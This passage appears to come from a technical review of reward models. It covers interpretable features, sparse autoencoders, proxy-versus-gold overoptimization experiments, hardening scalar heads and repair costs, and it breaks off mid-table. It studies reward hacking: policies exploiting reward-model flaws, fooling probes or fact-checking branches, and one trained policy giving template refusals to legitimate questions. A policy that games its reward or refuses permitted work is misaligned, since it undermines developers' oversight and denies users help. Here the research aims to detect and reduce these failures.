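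A breakdown by layer also gives locations rather than reasons. To get reasons, *reward-lens* derives directions for named concepts from contrasting pairs of texts, adds each direction to Skywork's internal vector, and records the change in score:

| Concept | Alignment with w | Score change per unit added |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 |
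| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 |

Developers can therefore get named features from a finished scalar model without retraining it. The names may be misleading, though, because confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet adding either one raises the score by a similar amount. The six directions may share something more general, such as the difference between a full answer and a poor one. The last column also adds little evidence beyond the alignments, because each value is about 2.9 times the alignment beside it. This would happen if the team added the directions close to the head, where the score is a projection onto w.

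### Sparse features and their labels

SARM, the model in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, computes its score as a weighted sum of sparse features, so the score depends on the active ones. Whether the features match the names GPT-4o gave them needs testing. Rescaling the safety feature partially tests this, because the researchers chose the feature on one dataset, RM-Bench, and measured the rise in the scores of safe responses on another, RewardBench 2.

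The effect carried over to new data, which is good evidence that the feature responds to safe answers in general. It is weaker evidence that the feature distinguishes them from unsafe ones. The comparison group, whose scores barely moved, combined unsafe answers to safety prompts with every answer to every other kind of prompt. If the unsafe answers had also gained points, the much larger number of unrelated answers could have hidden the change. Plotting the unsafe answers separately would show whether their scores rose too.

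A feature may also measure less than its label suggests. SARM's feature 58353, which GPT-4o linked to calculations and programming, has a positive weight, so a mathematical answer scores higher when the feature is active. One published example that activates it is a line giving option B as the final answer. The label does not show whether the feature responds only to correct mathematics or to anything that looks like mathematics.

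Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for safety features in ordinary scalar reward models, which they trained on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. Their autoencoder has 16,384 features and only reads the reward model's internal vectors, so its features play no part in the score. For each feature, the team computed

s = (activity on chosen responses − activity on rejected responses) / (total activity + C)

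where C is the average total activity over all features and stops rarely active ones from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest differences for their relevance to safety, from 1 to 5, and the team kept the 32 that got a 5. On a random sample of 500 features, people gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points.

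That agreement is reassuring, but people and GPT-4o saw the same example texts and agreed only on whether those texts concerned safety, not on what the feature does. For example, GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature, number 1472, as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful material. But its s is +0.59, which means that it was at least 3.9 times as active on the chosen responses as on the rejected ones, and the chosen ones are normally safer. The feature probably responds to text that discusses harm, including refusals that explain why a request is harmful. A developer who trusted the description and suppressed the feature might make the model less safe.

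To test whether the 32 features carry real information about safety, Shi and colleagues used them to choose which training pairs to corrupt. They reversed the labels on 5% of the pairs and trained new one-billion-parameter reward models:

| How the team chose the pairs | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| By the 32 features | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| By the reward model's own score gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
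| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |

The pairs selected using the features mattered for safety but hardly mattered for ordinary chat. Removing the 4% of pairs ranked lowest by the features also raised the safety score slightly, to 94.2. But with an autoencoder trained only on general text, the same procedure lowered the score to 90.3, so the result depends on the autoencoder's training.

These experiments support the claim that the features measure something related to safety. They don't show that the original reward model's score depends on those features, because the team changed the training data and trained new models instead of changing a feature inside the existing one. GPT-4o might also have picked out the same pairs by rating the safety of each pair directly, without any internal features.

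Verhoeven and colleagues had difficulty reproducing sparse features that Movva and others had published in 2025, whichever text representations and settings they used. Many of their features were strongly correlated and had almost identical descriptions. Even after they added a second training objective to get more distinct features, the six with the best-matching descriptions in one dataset were all about lists or prose, such as "written as narrative paragraphs, not a list" and "written as continuous prose, not a list".

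The team also tested how well each description matched its feature by having a language model judge 300 response pairs against the description, then correlating those judgments with the feature's activity. On the other dataset, the descriptions that passed a significance test had correlations from 0.22 to 0.79. A description with a correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in its feature, which is too little to count as an explanation.

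Verhoeven and colleagues used small autoencoders with at most 32 features, trained on the difference between two responses' vectors, so their result is not a failed replication of SARM or SAFER. Their check would also be useful for the larger autoencoders in those papers, because it tests whether a description predicts a feature's activity on new text, which a list of the feature's most typical examples does not.

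### Swapping a branch's text

For side branches, the most useful test is to change one branch's text, keep everything else the same, and measure the change in score. With the Apollo response, it would work like this:

1. Score the 382 kg answer with its real fact-check, which gives the right figure.
2. Replace only the fact-check with one of similar length that confirms the 382 kg figure, and score the answer again.
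3. Score it once more with the original fact-check reworded.
4. Repeat this for many responses, and report the average change and how often the preferred response in a pair changes.

The reworded version matters because a scorer might react to any unfamiliar text. With invented scores, the main possibilities are:

| Fact-check given to the scorer | Scorer uses the verdict | Scorer ignores the text | Scorer reacts to the wording |
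|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reworded, same verdict | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| False confirmation of 382 kg | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Only the first pattern would justify telling a user that the answer scored badly because it failed the fact-check. But a small change in the score wouldn't prove that the fact-check is useless. The entity branch might also include the right weight, and the scorer could use that when the fact-check changes, much as other paths can make up for a missing late layer in Skywork. The researchers should therefore also change every text that mentions the disputed fact.

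The ablation by Liu and colleagues can't replace this test, because removing a branch's text can't show whether the scorer was using the text's content. It isn't clear that anyone has run the swap on a reward model with side branches. The swap would take little compute, because the branch texts are ordinary input and each altered version needs only one more pass through the scorer, with no retraining.

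## Whether separate features resist reward hacking

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of responses, but a policy in training keeps generating new ones and shifts towards those the reward model overrates. A reward model can therefore rank benchmark pairs well and still produce a bad policy. Researchers have to optimise against a design to find out whether it resists hacking, tracking real quality as the reward model's score rises.

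### The gold reward model experiment

People can't read hundreds of responses to every prompt, so a gold reward model usually does the judging. Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*:

1. Choose a strong reward model and treat its scores as the truth.
2. Use it to label preference pairs, and train a second reward model, the proxy, on those labels.
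3. Optimise against the proxy with best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, a little more at each stage.
4. At each stage, score the resulting responses with both models.

The proxy score rises because the procedure selects for it. If the gold score rises too, the responses are getting better. If it levels off or falls while the proxy score keeps rising, the optimisation is exploiting flaws in the proxy.

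Researchers usually plot both scores against the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, this is log n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 405,

log 405 − 404/405 = 6.004 − 0.998 = 5.006

| Samples per prompt | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 32 | 2.50 |
| 256 | 4.55 |
| 405 | 5.01 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

Best-of-n sampling needs about 150 times as many samples to reach a divergence of 10 as to reach 5. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger divergences, so a reward model that works under best-of-405 sampling may still fail in policy training.

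Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gold score under best-of-n sampling follows d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and α and β are fitted constants. The score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls. If α were 1 and β were 0.3, for example, the peak would come at about 43 samples, so a test that stopped at 16 would show only improvement.

The gold model is also a model. If it shares the proxy's taste for long answers, the experiment counts padding as real quality.

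### Reasons to expect less hacking

Supporters of separate features argue that they give preference training fewer ways to learn the wrong reward. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) attributes reward hacking to large reward models that can fit limited data in many ways. Go and colleagues fit only 14 weights, which rules out most of those ways. If no feature score changes when an answer opens with a compliment, no choice of weights can reward the compliment.

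Whether a policy has to balance several attributes depends on how the reward combines them. Zhang and colleagues add that a policy can't maximise the total by improving helpfulness while neglecting verbosity. In a weighted sum, however, a gain in one attribute can offset a loss in another. With weights of 0.6 on correctness and 0.3 on helpfulness, a loss of 0.1 in correctness lowers the total by 0.06, and a gain of 0.2 in helpfulness raises it by the same amount. Any larger gain in helpfulness would increase the total despite the loss in correctness.

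Multiplying scores penalizes a single low score more than averaging does. Prasad and colleagues multiply scores for legibility, substance, and how well the response deals with a false claim. A response that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 receives 0.08 in total, while a plain average would give it 0.63. The policy therefore gains little from raising scores that are already high while another stays low. Multiplication still gives the policy no reward for improving a quality that isn't scored.

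### What a missing feature costs

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed that problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a 2020 paper. Their model has these conditions:

- People value several attributes of the world, and more of any one of them is better.
- The reward depends on only some of those attributes.
- Resources are limited, so that at some point more of one attribute means less of another.
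- The optimiser keeps going indefinitely.

An optimiser in this setting takes resources away from attributes the reward omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which this makes true utility arbitrarily low. That requires the losses on the omitted attributes to keep outweighing the gains on the rewarded ones.

Take medical answers with a limit of 300 words, split between detail and caveats. Suppose the true value of an answer is log(detail) + log(caveats), but the reward model has a feature only for detail:

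| Words of detail | Words of caveats | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | 3.91 | 9.43 |
| 150 | 150 | 5.01 | 10.02 |
| 290 | 10 | 5.67 | 7.97 |
| 299 | 1 | 5.70 | 5.70 |

True value rises at first because the starting answers had too little detail. It then falls while the reward slowly rises, following the same shape as the gold curve above. As the amount of caveats approaches zero, the logarithm falls without limit.

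The result shows that a short list of features isn't safe just because it is short. With only 14 weights, the reward model has little room to fit accidental patterns, but it also can't account for a quality that the features miss. The result doesn't show that every incomplete list leads to disaster. A drift penalty may stop the policy near the peak, and some qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, can often improve together.

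A scalar head can also neglect a quality. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared legal and policy answers with copies from which the appropriate caveats had been cut. Eight scalar reward models scored the original higher in only 60% of cases on average, and one of them did so in just 21%. A developer can read a list of features and notice that caveats are missing, but a scalar head has no such list to check.

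### More models to fool

Separate feature models also give a policy more components to exploit. A reward model with five side branches can overrate a response because of a mistake in any one of them. A fact-checking branch that relies only on what it learned in training might accept a confident, invented citation, and the scorer would then receive a false endorsement that an ordinary reward model doesn't take as input. Averaging over several models helps if they make different mistakes. But the five branches of the Structural Reward Model all start from the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model, so the same exploit could plausibly work on several of them.

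Liu and colleagues claim that their model is more robust than scalar and generative reward models. They support this with benchmark accuracy, and in their company test, policies were better when the reward model had branches. They don't report a proxy–gold curve. The company test compares finished policies, so it can't show whether quality had already started to fall, or how much longer policies could train against either reward model before it did.

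### Fourteen weights under best-of-n sampling

Go and colleagues tested their design under this kind of pressure in 2023, using models that are small by today's standards. A 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 model wrote 256 responses to each of 100 prompts. The researchers compared a standard reward model with two versions of their weighted sum, one using ratings from a three-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model and the other using ratings from GPT-3.5. They trained the standard reward model from the same three-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model. They tested the GPT-3.5 version only up to 16 responses per prompt.

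In one experiment, the team trained two copies, A and B, of each design on separate sets of 10,000 preference pairs. It then used best-of-n sampling to pick the response that A scored highest, and checked B's score for the same response. If A has learned a quirk of its own training data, this method will pick responses with that quirk, and B won't rate them as highly. The gap between A's and B's scores grew much less for the weighted sum than for the standard model, even with 256 responses to choose from.

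This supports the argument about few weights, since 14 weights are too few to fit many quirks. It is weaker evidence about hacking, because both copies of the weighted sum get their ratings from the same Flan-T5 model. If Flan-T5 wrongly rates a response as highly factual, A and B both go up and the gap stays small. The two standard models could differ in far more ways because each adjusted its own backbone.

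The team's other experiment used two gold reward models, both DeBERTa networks trained on larger preference datasets. Each gold model labelled the training pairs for the proxies. As n grew, the gap between proxy and gold scores widened for every design, but less for the weighted sums, whose gold scores also started to lag later.

A smaller gap between proxy and gold scores can come from a higher gold score or from a proxy score that rises less. Ratings stop at 10, so a response with full marks can raise its score only through the length feature. This ceiling may explain some of the advantage. It would still offer some protection, because a policy gains nothing from further optimizing a rating that is already at its maximum, but it wouldn't mean that the ratings track quality better.

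The Claude 2 comparison also included the standard model and a second dataset. It compares the response each model selects from 16 with a random one. The figures in brackets are standard errors over ten rounds, but the version with GPT-3.5 had only one round.

| Reward model | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, GPT-3.5 ratings | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| Weighted sum, Flan-T5 ratings | 0.742 (0.034) | 0.580 (0.045) |
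| Standard model | 0.588 (0.030) | 0.564 (0.037) |

HH-RLHF contains conversations with an assistant, and SHP contains questions and answers from online forums. The lower two rows use the same base model and preference data, so the feature-based model's lead of 0.154 on HH-RLHF is good evidence for splitting the judgement into features. Its lead on SHP is 0.016, which is well within the noise. Best-of-16 reaches a KL divergence of only 1.84, so these win rates mostly measure how well each reward model picks responses under light optimization pressure.

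### Joint training and a pair that did worse

Zhang and colleagues optimized more strongly against their joint model, SMORM, using up to 405 samples per prompt and, separately, PPO. The gold model was a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on all of Unified-Feedback, and the policy was a two-billion-parameter Gemma model.

The harder version of the test took place outside the training distribution. The reward models learned from Skywork's preference pairs and HelpSteer2's ratings, but the policy answered prompts from Unified-Feedback. With reward models built on Gemma, the gold scores behaved as follows:

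| Reward model | Gold score in PPO | Gold score in best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN, which removes length from the score | Falls | Rises modestly |
| GRM, which must also keep generating text | Rises | Falls as divergence grows |
| Separate preference and attribute models, averaged | Rises steadily | Rises, but ends up below the plain baseline |
| SMORM | Highest | Highest |

ODIN's decline during PPO suggests that the policy found something other than length to exploit, a weakness of any method that removes only one specific bias. The result comes from Zhang and colleagues' own run of ODIN in a deliberately difficult setting.

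The averaged pair is the closest thing here to a design with separate feature models. It beat ODIN and GRM, two methods meant to prevent reward hacking, in both tests. In best-of-n sampling, however, an ordinary scalar model did better than all three.

Zhang and colleagues blame the weak attribute model, and a little algebra shows why that is plausible. Suppose each model's score equals true quality plus an independent error, with an error variance of 1 for the preference model and v for the attribute model. The average of the two scores then has an error variance of

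(1 + v)/4

which is below 1 only if v is below 3. With v = 1, averaging halves the error variance. With v = 9, it raises it to 2.5, and best-of-n sampling then picks more responses for their errors. A second model helps only if it is nearly as good as the first, or if its mistakes tend to cancel the first one's.

For the in-distribution tests, the reward models were trained on 20,000 Unified-Feedback pairs, and the joint model was again also trained on HelpSteer2. In PPO, the plain model's gold score rose slowly and then fell while its proxy score kept climbing, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. GRM's gold score rose faster before it fell, and the joint model's rose throughout. In best-of-n sampling with Gemma, the plain model's gold score fell, GRM's levelled off and the joint model's kept rising.

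When the reward models were built on Mistral 7B, a stronger backbone, the plain model showed no clear hacking even outside the training distribution. The joint model still had better gold scores, but the hacking it was meant to prevent had mostly disappeared, so it is hard to know how much attribute training would add to the much stronger reward models that developers use now.

These experiments also weaken one reason for expecting the design to work, which is that policies have to satisfy a list of attributes. Policies trained with the scalar head alone did about as well as those trained with both heads. The benefit therefore seems to come from how training on the ratings changes the backbone.

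In the out-of-distribution setting, the gold model and the proxies learned from different datasets, whose annotators may have had different preferences. A proxy that accurately learned Skywork's preferences could therefore lose gold points without any exploitation, because Unified-Feedback's annotators disagreed with them.

### Template refusals

*Pragma-VL* compares three reward models in policy training. All three use the same seven-billion-parameter backbone for images and text, and the same training data. GPT-4o rated each response in that data for helpfulness and harmlessness, from −2 to 2, and chose how to weight the two ratings based on the question.

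- The single-head model predicts only the weighted score.
- The sequential model is the one described earlier, in which a small final network turns two frozen ratings into a score.
- The parallel model learns the two ratings and the weighted score together, each with its own head. The policy trains on the weighted head.

The policy generated 32 responses per prompt, and GPT-4o judged the results. Win rates are against the original model, which scores 50 by definition. The accuracy column covers pairs whose labelled scores differ by at least two points.

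| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | BeaverTails-V helpfulness | BeaverTails-V harmlessness | SPA-VL helpfulness | Successful attacks (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 48.75 |
| Single head | 79.1 | 13.94 | 29.08 | 7.98 | 37.30 |
| Sequential | 85.5 | 51.44 | 52.63 | 38.40 | 48.45 |
| Parallel | 96.3 | 62.65 | 67.91 | 87.17 | 31.66 |

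The policy trained on the single head learned to give the same template refusal to dangerous and legitimate questions. Its reward model had ranked 79% of pairs correctly, so that accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Results on attacks even improved, because a policy that refuses everything is hard to trick. A weak drift penalty may have contributed. With the penalty's coefficient at 0.01, the ideal policy multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000 for every advantage of 0.1 in score.

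The team had tried to prevent this by replacing some of the rejected responses in the training pairs with formulaic outputs that a single-head model had produced under optimisation. According to the description, all three reward models used these data, so the single head failed even after training on examples of this kind of output. Those examples may also explain some of the other two models' resistance.

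The sequential model is the only one of the three whose score depends on the ratings alone, and it gained little. It made the policy worse on SPA-VL's helpfulness test. The team blames errors that pass from the ratings to the final score. Another problem is that the final network receives only the two ratings, not the question. Suppose a response has a helpfulness of 2 and a harmlessness of −1. Its correct score is 1.1 for a mostly harmless question, where the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, but −0.1 for a riskier question, where they are 0.3 and 0.7. The final network has to give the same score in both cases. A gate that reads the prompt, like ArmoRM's, would remove this limit, so the result is stronger evidence against this sequential model than against attribute scores in general.

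The parallel model's advantage is probably smaller than the table suggests. Its scores are identical to those of the complete Pragma-VL method, which first fine-tunes the policy to recognise risky images. *Pragma-VL* doesn't say whether the other two policies had this fine-tuning. If they didn't, a fairer comparison is the version with policy training only, which scored 58.50 for helpfulness on BeaverTails-V and 67.55 on SPA-VL, still well above the sequential model. GPT-4o also both labelled the training data and judged the results, so a policy could score well by learning GPT-4o's preferences.

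As with SMORM, the best results came from a model that uses the ratings to train its backbone and a separate head to produce the score. Neither model's protection against reward hacking depended on computing the final score from named features.

### A probe as the reward

Prasad and colleagues tested a reward that reads internal features directly. They wanted a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to make fewer false claims. Checking such claims normally requires a larger model with web search, so they trained probes, small networks that read a model's internal vectors, to imitate the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training works like this:

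1. One probe marks the factual claims in a response, and another estimates which are false.
2. The policy reconsiders each suspicious claim in a separate context. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a suitable passage.
3. A further probe estimates whether the retraction or correction solves the problem. Its score is multiplied by the scores for legibility and substance.
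4. Reinforcement learning makes well-scored passages more likely.

During training, a frozen copy of the original model processes the policy's text, and the reward probes compute the reward from that copy's vectors. The policy can therefore influence the reward only through what it writes. If the probes used the policy's own vectors, training could change those vectors to raise the reward without making the text more accurate.

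The policy could still learn to write text that fools the probe. One test is to sample many passages from the trained policy and keep the one the probe scores highest. If the probe could no longer tell good passages from bad ones after training, this selection would not improve the results, or would favour the passage that best fooled the probe. Prasad and colleagues found that choosing the best of 32 still improved the results, mainly because the chosen retractions and corrections were better. The probe could therefore still rank outputs usefully after the policy had trained against it.

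This evidence is encouraging, but it concerns one narrow quality. A probe can also rank passages correctly while giving all of them inflated scores. The reported 58% reduction in hallucinations comes mostly from the system around the policy. Of the 58 points, 35 come from placing corrections in the response, which makes later claims more accurate, 13 come from the corrections themselves, and only 10 come from a reduction in the policy's own tendency to make false claims.

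### Hardening a single head

The alternative to separate features is to make a scalar head harder to exploit. HARVE first measured how bad the problem is, using a benchmark of 1,203 pairs. Each pair has a good response and a "hacked" one with a specific flaw, such as fake authority, a missing step of reasoning, or an answer to a slightly different question. An existing benchmark supplied 419 of the pairs. For the other 784, which are professional pairs, two attorneys prepared the good responses and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to include a flaw. The rewritten versions are almost exactly as long as the originals, so a preference for length can't explain the results.

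On the 967 test pairs, eight scalar models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters scored the good response higher between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time. Size did not reliably predict accuracy, since the 20-billion-parameter model was right on 79.9% of pairs and a 3-billion-parameter model on 82.8%. The models also had different weaknesses. On one kind of fake authority, the smallest Skywork model was right in 34% of cases and a small InternLM2 model in 94%.

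The team then edited the head's weight vector w without training anything. For each kind of flaw, it takes the pairs that fool the model and averages the difference between the hacked and the good response's vectors. This average is the direction in which the model's internal vector moves when the trick works. With P as the projection onto all the directions found this way, the new head is

w_new = w − αPw

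where α sets the strength of the edit. For an average difference Δ between fooled pairs, PΔ = Δ, so the new score gap is

w_new·Δ = (1 − α)(w·Δ)

At strength α = 1, the average fooled pair becomes a tie, and the good response wins only when α is above 1. For example, take w = (2, 1), a good response with h = (1, 0) and a hacked one with h = (0.8, 0.6). The hacked response scores 2.2 and the good one 2.0. With α = 1.25, w becomes (2.125, 0.625), and the good response scores 2.125 to the hacked one's 2.075. The strengths the team selected for its eight models all exceed 1, ranging from 1.10 to 2.50.

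On average across the results table, the edit raised accuracy on the targeted flaws from 62.3% to 86.2%, while the better of two fine-tuning methods reached 69.6%. Accuracy on the other flaws rose only from 79.9% to 80.9%. In its summary, the team reports a slightly smaller gain on the targeted flaws, 21.1 points. On the Hard setting of RM-Bench, the average rose by 5.3 points, but one model's 20.7-point gain accounts for half of that.

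All of these tests use fixed responses, with no policy training. GPT-5-mini wrote the professional hacked responses without optimizing them against the edited head. Training would push a policy toward whatever the edited head still overrates. The head is linear and reads a vector of several thousand numbers, so removing three or four directions leaves many others that a policy could exploit.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, use sparse features to change how the head learns. Their idea is that a response that really addresses a prompt should contain enough information to reconstruct it, whereas padding and flattery could accompany any prompt. They train a decoder to predict the prompt's vector from the response's sparse features, with four different responses to each prompt so that accidents of style average out.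 The squared error of the prediction, s, is low when the response fits the prompt. The reward model then trains with

loss = −log σ((r_chosen − r_rejected) + k(s_chosen − s_rejected))

where r is its score and k a constant. Suppose the chosen response leads by 0.8 and also fits the prompt better, so that the added term is −0.3. The loss goes up from 0.37 to 0.47, and training widens the lead further. If the chosen response fits the prompt worse, the added term is positive and training widens the lead less. The resulting score equals the ordinary one minus k times s. In use, the model needs neither the decoder nor the sparse features.

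To test the nine-billion-parameter version, the researchers rewrote good responses to be longer, then shortened the longer versions without changing their content. The ordinary reward model scored the shorter version higher only 24.6% of the time, and the new one did so 48.0% of the time, close to an even split. When one long response stayed on topic and another drifted off it, the ordinary model scored the on-topic one higher 50.0% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 64.2% for the new model.

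RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. When used to select among eight responses, the new model raised the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 from 48.3% to 49.9%, while the uncorrected win rate stayed at 41.0%. Best-of-8 sampling reaches a divergence of 1.2, so this test applies even less optimization pressure than the one with Claude 2.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their signal, s, can favor the worse response. It scores a refusal as a poor fit for a dangerous prompt, so they switch off the extra term for about 7% of training pairs. Safety accuracy still fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. The signal also doesn't measure truth. An answer that wrongly gives 382 kg for the Apollo 11 samples is on topic, so a policy could keep giving it without any penalty from s.

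## Whether parts can be repaired or replaced cheaply

Policy training keeps exposing flaws in reward models, so developers have to repair the models repeatedly. A modular design could make repairs easier by letting a developer trace a fault to one part and change only that part. Attribute heads on a frozen backbone nearly allow this. Side branches make faults easier to locate, but replacing a branch can mean retraining the scorer that takes its text as input.

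### From recurring faults to branches

Liu and colleagues designed the five branches of the Structural Reward Model around recurring faults, and their tally has a product example for each type:

| Fault | Share | Example | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic mismatch | 38.7% | Treats "portable charger" and "power bank" as different things | Semantic |
| Missing knowledge | 22.1% | Lacks the properties of graphene fabric | Entity |
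| Factual inconsistency | 15.4% | Overstated battery life | Fact-checking |
| Repetition | 13.2% | Several near-identical recommendations | Quality |
| Wrong tone | 9.8% | Technical specifications in casual language | Style |

The shares add up to 99.2%, so nearly every fault in the tally is assigned to a branch. A perfect fact-checking branch would remove at most 15.4% of these faults, while a semantic branch that fixed only half of the mismatches would remove 19.4%. The shares don't measure severity, however, and Liu and colleagues report that most of the cases marked as critical in users' complaints involved factual errors.

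When the finished model misjudges a response, a developer can read the five texts to find the error. If the fact-check lists a false battery claim as true, the error is in that branch. If it lists the claim as false and the score is still high, the error is in the scorer, and a better branch may not help. Branches make diagnosis easier because a developer can't separate these two kinds of error in a scalar head.

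### Why a new branch can mean a new scorer

Suppose the developer replaces the fact-checking branch with a more accurate one:

1. The scorer learned from preference pairs with the old branch's texts attached, so it learned how that branch words a failed check.
2. It also learned how far to trust those checks, given how often they were wrong.
3. The new branch uses different wording and makes fewer mistakes, but the scorer's weights still suit the old one.
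4. To remove the mismatch, the developer runs the new branch on both responses in every training pair and trains the scorer again.
5. Retraining can change how the scorer uses the other four texts, so the developer has to retest for every type of fault.

A fixed format, such as "passed" or "failed", would keep the wording consistent when a branch is replaced, but the weight given to the branch's verdict would still need to change. Suppose the old branch flags one response in each pair, and the other response is better 70% of the time. If the branch's mistakes are unrelated to the other evidence, the right weight for its verdict is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. For a new branch that is right 95% of the time, the right weight is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94 points.

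When all the other evidence in a pair favours the flagged response by 1.5 points, the model still picks the wrong response, even though the branch has improved greatly. The unchanged scorer puts the flagged response ahead by 0.65 and gives it a 66% chance of being better. With the right weight, it would trail by 1.44 and have a 19% chance.

If each of the 1.8 million preference samples in the company dataset is a pair, replacing one of the five branches means generating 3.6 million new texts. The developer can reuse the other four branches' 14.4 million texts if someone stored them, which avoids four-fifths of the generation. The scorer still has to be retrained, though a short round of fine-tuning on a sample of the pairs might be enough.

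Even full retraining doesn't guarantee an improvement. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) studies systems in which one model's output feeds another, and describes two ways a better first model can make the retrained second model worse. The second model may be too simple to use the improved output, or it may need more training examples than the developer has.

Replacing a rating with a more accurate one can make a weighted sum of ratings worse at predicting preferences. Suppose people like a medium amount of detail, and an inaccurate rating for detail happened to drop when answers got too long. A more accurate rating would keep rising, and a weighted sum can only reward more detail or less, so it couldn't favor a medium amount. A language model that reads branch texts is more flexible, so its more likely problem is a shortage of training examples.

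### Refitting a head, a gate or a few weights

Attribute heads are much easier to replace. A developer who has new correctness ratings and the saved vectors that Wang and colleagues used for ArmoRM can refit the correctness head by linear regression. The other 18 heads don't change, because the heads share no weights and the squared error is a sum over attributes. The verbosity head is a partial exception. The model subtracts its rating from all the others, so refitting it changes those adjusted ratings too.

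After a head is replaced, the gate needs refitting because it learned its weights with the old head in place. Wang and colleagues trained their gate from saved vectors on a single GPU for 10,000 steps of 1,024 pairs each, about ten passes over a million pairs. Go and colleagues' weighted sum has only 14 weights to refit, but a new question requires rating every training response on it.

| Design | What the developer changes | What has to run again | What stays as it was |
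|---|---|---|---|
| Side branches | One branch | That branch on every training pair, then the scorer's training | The other branches |
| Weighted sum of ratings | One question | The rating model on that question, then a regression | The other ratings |
| Attribute heads on a frozen backbone | One head | One regression, then the gate's training | The backbone and the other heads |
| Scalar head trained end to end | The preference data | The whole model's training | Nothing |

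These repairs can't add information that the backbone's vector lacks. They take little compute because the backbone is frozen, not because the attributes are named. A developer could save the same vectors and refit a single scalar head on them with equally little compute, and HARVE's edit to a scalar head needs no training.

These costs are inferred from the designs, because neither team reports a repair. Liu and colleagues describe their design as easy to optimise one dimension at a time, but they don't replace a branch and measure the effect on its fault and on the other four branches. A useful test would retrain a branch and a scalar model on the same number of new labels, then compare GPU hours, faults removed and new errors.

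### A surprisingly fast middle figure

Liu and colleagues timed three kinds of reward model, in seconds per 1,000 samples:

| Reward model | Public data | Company data |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 18.7 | 21.3 |
| Structural Reward Model | 22.8 | 25.4 |
| Generative | 92.5 | 106.1 |

At the public-data speeds, scoring 16 responses to each of 1,000 prompts would take about 5 minutes with the scalar model, 6 with the Structural Reward Model and 25 with the generative one. At these speeds, the branches add only 22% to the scalar model's time.

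That is hard to reconcile with five text generators of eight billion parameters each. Liu and colleagues credit running the branches in parallel, but the scorer still has to wait for the branches' texts. If the scalar model is about the size of one branch, each branch needs roughly 18.7 seconds to read 1,000 samples, and the scorer needs at least as long again. The total is then at least 37.4 seconds even with all five branches running in parallel, not counting the time they take to generate text.

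The figure could still be right in at least three ways:

- The models may work as an assembly line, with the scorer handling one batch while the branches write about the next. This needs more hardware. With one device per model, six devices would be in use for 22.8 seconds, a total of 137 device-seconds. A generative model on one device would use 92.5.
- The branches may have written their texts before the timing began. A developer can do that for a fixed benchmark, but not in reinforcement learning, where every response is new.
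- The team may have timed the version in its appendix, which has a small semantic encoder and a "lightweight" head that combines the branches' features. That version could be fast, but it isn't the model whose scorer reads five written texts.

The extra time is 4.1 seconds on both datasets, even though the scalar model takes 14% longer on the company data. If the company samples are longer, the branches should have taken longer to process them. A constant difference makes more sense if the timing covered only the scorer's processing of five short texts. In the caffeine example, each branch generates a phrase or a sentence. Five texts of 20 tokens would lengthen a 500-token input by a fifth, adding about 3.7 seconds.

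Liu and colleagues don't report the hardware, model sizes or text lengths for this test, so the 22.8 seconds can't be converted into a cost. They acknowledge that the design needs more computation than a scalar model and that the added texts can make the input too long.

### What the labels cost

ArmoRM's heads were trained on 585,400 rated examples. The attribute head in SMORM, Zhang and colleagues' joint model, was trained on 20,000. SMORM also needs preference pairs, but those are easier to collect than ratings.

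SMORM's smaller set may nevertheless have cost more to make than ArmoRM's, because people rated its examples. They supplied about 100,000 ratings for its source, HelpSteer2, under strict quality control. ArmoRM's examples have about 1.9 million ratings, but three-quarters of the examples come from UltraFeedback and Prometheus, whose labels come mostly from GPT models. Both models use public data, so these costs matter mainly to a developer who needs ratings for a new domain.

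A large set of AI ratings can be a better choice than a smaller set of human ratings, at least with a stronger backbone. When Zhang and colleagues used Mistral 7B, training on UltraFeedback, which has AI ratings, gave a RewardBench score about ten points higher than training on HelpSteer2, which has human ratings. With Gemma, training on HelpSteer2 alone gave the better attribute model, even though UltraFeedback is 12 times as large. Zhang and colleagues argue that the human ratings are worth the effort.

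Another way to save money is to buy only the labels that will teach the model most. Laguna and colleagues do this for their Concept Bottleneck Reward Model with a quantity called expected information gain. It measures how much a label should reduce the model's uncertainty about its own parameters. For a question such as "which of these two responses is more correct?", several sampled versions of the model each give a probability, p, and

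expected information gain = entropy of the average p − average entropy of each p

For a yes-or-no answer, entropy is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and falls to 0 at certainty. With two versions of the model:

| First version | Second version | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Gain in bits |
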